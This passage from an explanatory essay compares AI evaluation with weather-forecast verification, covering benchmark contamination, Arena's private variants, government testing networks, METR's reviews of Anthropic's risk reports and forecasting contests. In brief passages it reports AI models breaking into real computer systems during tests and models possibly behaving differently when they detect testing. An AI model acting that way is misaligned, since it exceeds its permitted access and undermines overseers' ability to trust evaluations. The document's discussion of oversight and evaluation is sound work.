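| Human baseline | Ten office workers, one attempt at each task with the same tools; average 91% |
| Computing used | 9.6 million output tokens, $96 |
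| Changes from version 1 | The grading program had rejected nine correct answers that ended in a space; the old score was 83.9% |
| Stored results | All 800 transcripts and grades, available to approved testers |

Like an ensemble's reliability table, the row that counts tasks by number of correct attempts lets readers calculate several scores. The model solved 188 tasks at least once (94%) and 142 tasks every time (71%). Someone whose product allows two tries can calculate that at least one would succeed 91.3% of the time. Readers can also easily check the row for mistakes, because the five counts have to add up to 200 tasks and the correct attempts to 680.

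One way for a second organisation to reproduce the score is to grade the stored transcripts again. If it uses the same program, it should get exactly the same result for the 160 tasks that the program marks. The AI grader may mark a few of the others differently the second time.

Running the model again will give a slightly different score, because its answers vary. It gave mixed results on only 46 of the 200 tasks, and based on the counts for those tasks, two complete runs should differ by less than about 2.5 points in 95% of cases. A second score of 84% would therefore be consistent with the first, while 79% would suggest that something had changed, such as the harness or the model behind the public interface.

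The published interval of 80.7% to 89.0% is wider because it estimates how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind. A tester who used it to judge a repeat run would therefore accept some results that ought to raise suspicion. If the developer withdraws the October version of the model, nobody can repeat the test, and the stored transcripts become the only way to check the score.

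## Who would collect AI evaluation scores and check them

AI companies test their own models and publish the results, much as weather centres score their own forecasts, but they work under different conditions. WMO can rely on the centres' self-reported scores because new weather arrives every day, the centres share their observations, most are public bodies, and many users can check the forecasts themselves.

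### Why self-reported scores work for weather

Each day's weather is a new test of the forecasts, and no centre can see the outcome early or do much to influence it. Most AI benchmarks consist of questions and answers written in advance, which often stay in use for months or years. A developer can train on them by accident, or test its models on them repeatedly.

Weather centres need each other's observations, but AI companies don't depend on each other in this way, and they keep their training data and many internal test results to themselves. Sharing test questions would also spoil many tests, since a question is of little use once every developer has the answer. An AI exchange would therefore have to keep its questions and answers secret, while WMO members freely share the equivalent, their station readings.

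Public weather services have to rely on their own forecasts, however well those forecasts score, but an AI company can win customers and investors with a good score on launch day. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. He means safety work in general, but the same pressure affects what companies choose to measure and publish. Benton was about to join METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models and whose reviews of Anthropic are discussed below.

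Independent checking is easier for AI than for weather in one respect. Few people outside a weather centre could afford to rerun its physics-based model, but anyone can pay to put questions to a released AI model. Artificial Analysis and ARC Prize compare models this way. Outsiders can't test models that a company uses only internally, and they can't be sure that the model behind a public interface is still the one the company tested.

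### Test questions in the training data

Language models learn from text, much of it from the web. If a test's questions and answers are online, a model may learn them before it is tested, a problem called contamination.

METR's best-known measure of AI progress estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. Many of the tasks come from HCAST, a collection that METR published in 2025. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that about 34% of the HCAST tasks, 64 in all, have public solutions, as METR acknowledges. METR used 97 of the HCAST tasks for its measure, and it is unclear how many of the 64 are among them.

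Suppose a model solves 50% of the tasks it has never seen and 90% of those whose solutions were in its training data. If 34% of a test's tasks had solutions in the training data, the model would score about 64%. The model may not remember a solution just because it was public, so the actual effect could be much smaller. Secret questions help, but testers of a closed model have to send them to the developer's computers, and the developer may keep them unless it has agreed not to.

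Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among the limitations of the company's own assessment.

### Choosing which variant to publish

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their contests.

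Companies can also enter unreleased models anonymously. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that between January and March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4, Meta entered 27 private variants and Google entered ten. The companies did not have to publish the results of variants they never released.

Picking the best of several results raises the score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each has a true rating of 1,200, and luck in the voting gives each measured rating a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of two results would average about 1,206, the best of ten about 1,215 and the best of 27 about 1,220.

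Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere. The copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the difference between the identical copies' ratings is within the margin of error. This is correct, since each rating is uncertain by about 20 points either way. But a company that can try again and publish the better rating benefits from this random variation.

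The operators' stronger argument is that voting continues after the release. The new votes did not affect which variant was chosen, so they gradually dilute the lucky earlier votes. LMArena puts the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to shrink to zero as more votes come in. An 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of contests instead of 50%.

Singh and colleagues simulated a much larger effect, but their figures are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants, and the second implies about 27 points. LMArena objects that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily. Outsiders don't know the true spread, so they can't tell how much testing 27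 variants helped Meta.

Some variants really are better than others, and LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find them. This helps the public only if the company releases the variant it tested. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its ranked version of Llama 4 Maverick was customised to appeal to human voters. In the same statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), LMArena promised to add the version that Meta had released.

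Private testing also gives companies training data. Singh and colleagues trained a model without Arena data, then again with Arena data as 70% of the mix. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 requests judged by an AI model, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is not the Arena, because no people vote in it. Singh and colleagues report that the two correlate at 98.6%. But that correlation is across existing models, and a model tuned to one test may not gain as much on the other.

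One disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. LMArena says Singh and colleagues wrongly put the share of open models at 8.8%, and that the correct figure is 40.9%. Their paper reports 8.9% of the data for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models whose developers publish only the weights (the numbers that training produces). Together these make 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

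Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere competes on the leaderboard, as they disclose. LMArena was defending its own product. The market research firm Sacra notes in *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* that Arena also sells private tests to the AI companies it ranks.

Arena has since tightened its rules. According to the April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model that voters tested before its release keeps a "preliminary" score until it has enough new votes. A company that puts a model on Arena early must confirm in writing that it will release the same model to the public. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 public models had quietly dropped out of the voting, while the official list named only 47.

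Arena did not adopt the researchers' main recommendation, which was to publish every score, including those of private variants, so readers of the leaderboard still can't see how many variants a company tried. The researchers also suggested allowing at most three variants at a time, but Arena sets no fixed limit.

### Joint testing by governments

In November 2024, governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's AI Security Institute lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (UK AISI, 2026). The United Kingdom coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

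The network ran its first joint test in November 2024. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

The third exercise, published in July 2025, dealt with agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the problem areas as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led the exercise. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). UK AISI names every member except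 the United States among the participants.

These exercises were meant to improve testing methods rather than to rank models. So far they have mainly produced guidance and a better understanding of what remains unsettled. The network published a best-practice document in 2026, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports on the members' discussions. The exercises are more like the research comparisons of weather forecasts in 1979–80 than the monthly exchange that followed.

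The institutes are public bodies and don't sell AI models, but they may have national interests to defend. The American institute, CAISI, hosted the network's meeting in December 2025, where members reached a preliminary consensus on automated tests. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, wrote in its account of the meeting that CAISI will continue to advocate for US interests in the network.

### What METR's reviews added

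METR's work on Anthropic shows what an outside reviewer can add to a company's own account. Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 covers February to July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company used the report to raise its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

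Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the internal version of Anthropic's report for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

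Readers of the public report could not have reached all these conclusions themselves, because Anthropic had left out some examples that led METR to believe the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review therefore supported the rating but weakened the argument for it. A rating that depends on a model's limited abilities also becomes less reliable as models become more capable.

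A second review had a similar result. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public wording was accurate for that indicator, but "about two" would have been more informative. METR's reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, and found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

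METR's access and Anthropic's control over the text differed from one project to the next:

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could use | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Opus 5.5, September | Access to the model over ten business days | Review and edit the summary |
| Review of misalignment risk, October | The internal risk report | Veto or redact it (it made no redactions) |
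| Assessment of AI's effect on research speed, November | Extensive non-public data | Redact any non-public information |

In the September project, METR (2026) worked without pay and approved the final text. In November it had much better access, but could show readers less of what it found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had been made and whether they mattered, so readers at least know they are relying on its judgement.

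Preparing evidence for an outsider can also reveal mistakes. After some of its models broke into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

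SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and any authority it has over Anthropic exists only as long as Anthropic allows it. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

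A month later, Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). This answers part of the criticism, but METR still depends on Anthropic's consent. METR has shown in its reviews that it is willing to disagree with the company. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research.

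### Other possible collectors

The research group Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects published results for others. It mostly works with released models, so it needs little cooperation from the companies that develop them. But it has financial ties to at least one of these companies. OpenAI commissioned Epoch's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to most of the problems.

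University groups can be more independent but often lack the money to run evaluations. One run of ARC-AGI-3 can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and new models appear every few weeks. Chatbot Arena began as an academic project, and the companies whose models it ranks are now its customers.

Regulators have the most power. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. The Commission's AI Office already receives reports on the most advanced models under the code of practice. But a regulator needs technical staff to evaluate models, and it may have to keep much of what it learns confidential.

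| Collector | Independence | Access | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government network | Public bodies with national interests | Depends on each institute's arrangements | None of its own |
| EU AI Office | Public regulator | Company reports, documents and models | Can demand information and impose fines |
| METR | Nonprofit with social ties to companies | From ordinary model access to internal systems | None |
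| Epoch AI | Research group that has worked for OpenAI | Mostly released models | None |
| University groups | Often high, if companies don't fund them | Mostly released models | None |
| Arena | Company with AI developers as customers | Released models and private variants | Can remove a model from its leaderboard |

None of these organisations combines independence, full access and power over the companies. But several organisations could divide the work, as in the weather exchange, where WMO makes the rules and ECMWF collects the scores. A regulator could require companies to take part, while a technical organisation runs the tests and publishes the results.

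### Forecasting contests

Evaluators can also test AI models by having them forecast future events. This is the closest AI counterpart to weather verification, because nobody knows the answers when the models make their forecasts. ECMWF's AI Weather Quest does this for weather, and the forecasting website Metaculus does it for world events. Typical Metaculus questions are how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing by a certain date.

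According to *FutureEval* (2026), Metaculus runs major AI models with a fixed prompt and holds separate tournaments for bots that outside developers build. This resembles the split between a standard and an adapted harness. Professional forecasters answer some of the tournament questions, which provides a human baseline.

Metaculus compares the two sides by the probability each gave to what happened. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability divided by the professionals'. If the bots gave an event a 50% chance, the professionals gave it 60% and it happened, the bots score 100 × ln(0.50/0.60), or −18. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for each season in which a team of top bots faced the professionals:

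| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant lead for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In summer 2026, ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time. These two figures give a 95% confidence interval of roughly six points either side of the result. The bots have therefore closed most or all of the 2025 gap, but either team could still be a few points better.

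The questions change every season, so the bots' raw accuracy would not show whether they had improved. The professionals provide a reference, much as forecasts from the frozen ERA5 system do for ECMWF, although people, unlike a frozen system, can get better or worse. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that such a reference is necessary because even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

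The result also depends on which bots are in the team. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. If an organiser picks the ten best bots by their results on the same questions used for the comparison, the team benefits from luck, just as a company does when it publishes the best of several variants. It is safer to choose the bots by their results on other questions. Compared individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

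The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a separate contest that points to the same conclusion. The contest compares AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records.

Forecasting contests still cover only a small part of what people need to know about AI models. They don't test whether a model can write secure code or help someone make a weapon. They are also slow, because a question about the next quarter takes months to resolve, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Other tests can copy part of the method by using questions written after the model's training ended.

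### Whether to make an exchange compulsory

When publication is voluntary, a company that publishes a poor result while its competitors hide theirs is at a disadvantage. Requiring all companies to publish their results removes that disadvantage, which is why Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every result.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the industry will probably need shared technical standards for managing the risk of losing control of AI, enforced uniformly across companies and countries. But she thinks it is too early to focus on verification, because companies make few claims precise enough to verify and the methods for measuring this risk are not yet settled. She has worked on METR's investigations but writes in a personal capacity.

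As a first step, Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their evidence. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods, and scientists elsewhere could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge whether an evaluator had done its job well.

One objection to fixed standards is that AI tests quickly go out of date. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research were saturated by August 2026, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure. If an AI exchange kept its tests for as long as WMO has kept its grid, those tests would soon be saturated.

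This is a good argument against fixed questions but a weaker one against fixed rules. Metaculus asks new questions every season and can still compare bots with professionals. An AI exchange could likewise replace its questions often, keeping some overlap between old and new, without changing its rules on attempts, averaging and error bars.

Compulsory scores would also give companies more reason to tune their models to the test. Cotra notes that companies already report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to game them. New questions make it harder to memorize answers, but a developer can still train for the type of question, as the ArenaHard experiment shows. The exchange would therefore need some tests whose format companies do not know in advance, and these would be harder to standardize.

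Publishing some results could be dangerous. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon might help someone make one, and criminals could use a ranking of models by hacking ability to choose a model. Companies could send such results to a government institute and publish only ordinary scores. But outsiders could then no longer check the results that matter most for safety.

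Four competing companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have already taken part in a common assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes this pilot study of the risk from AI agents that companies use internally. METR reports that, apart from exceptions it notes, redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. But participation was voluntary, so any of the four could decline to join the next assessment.
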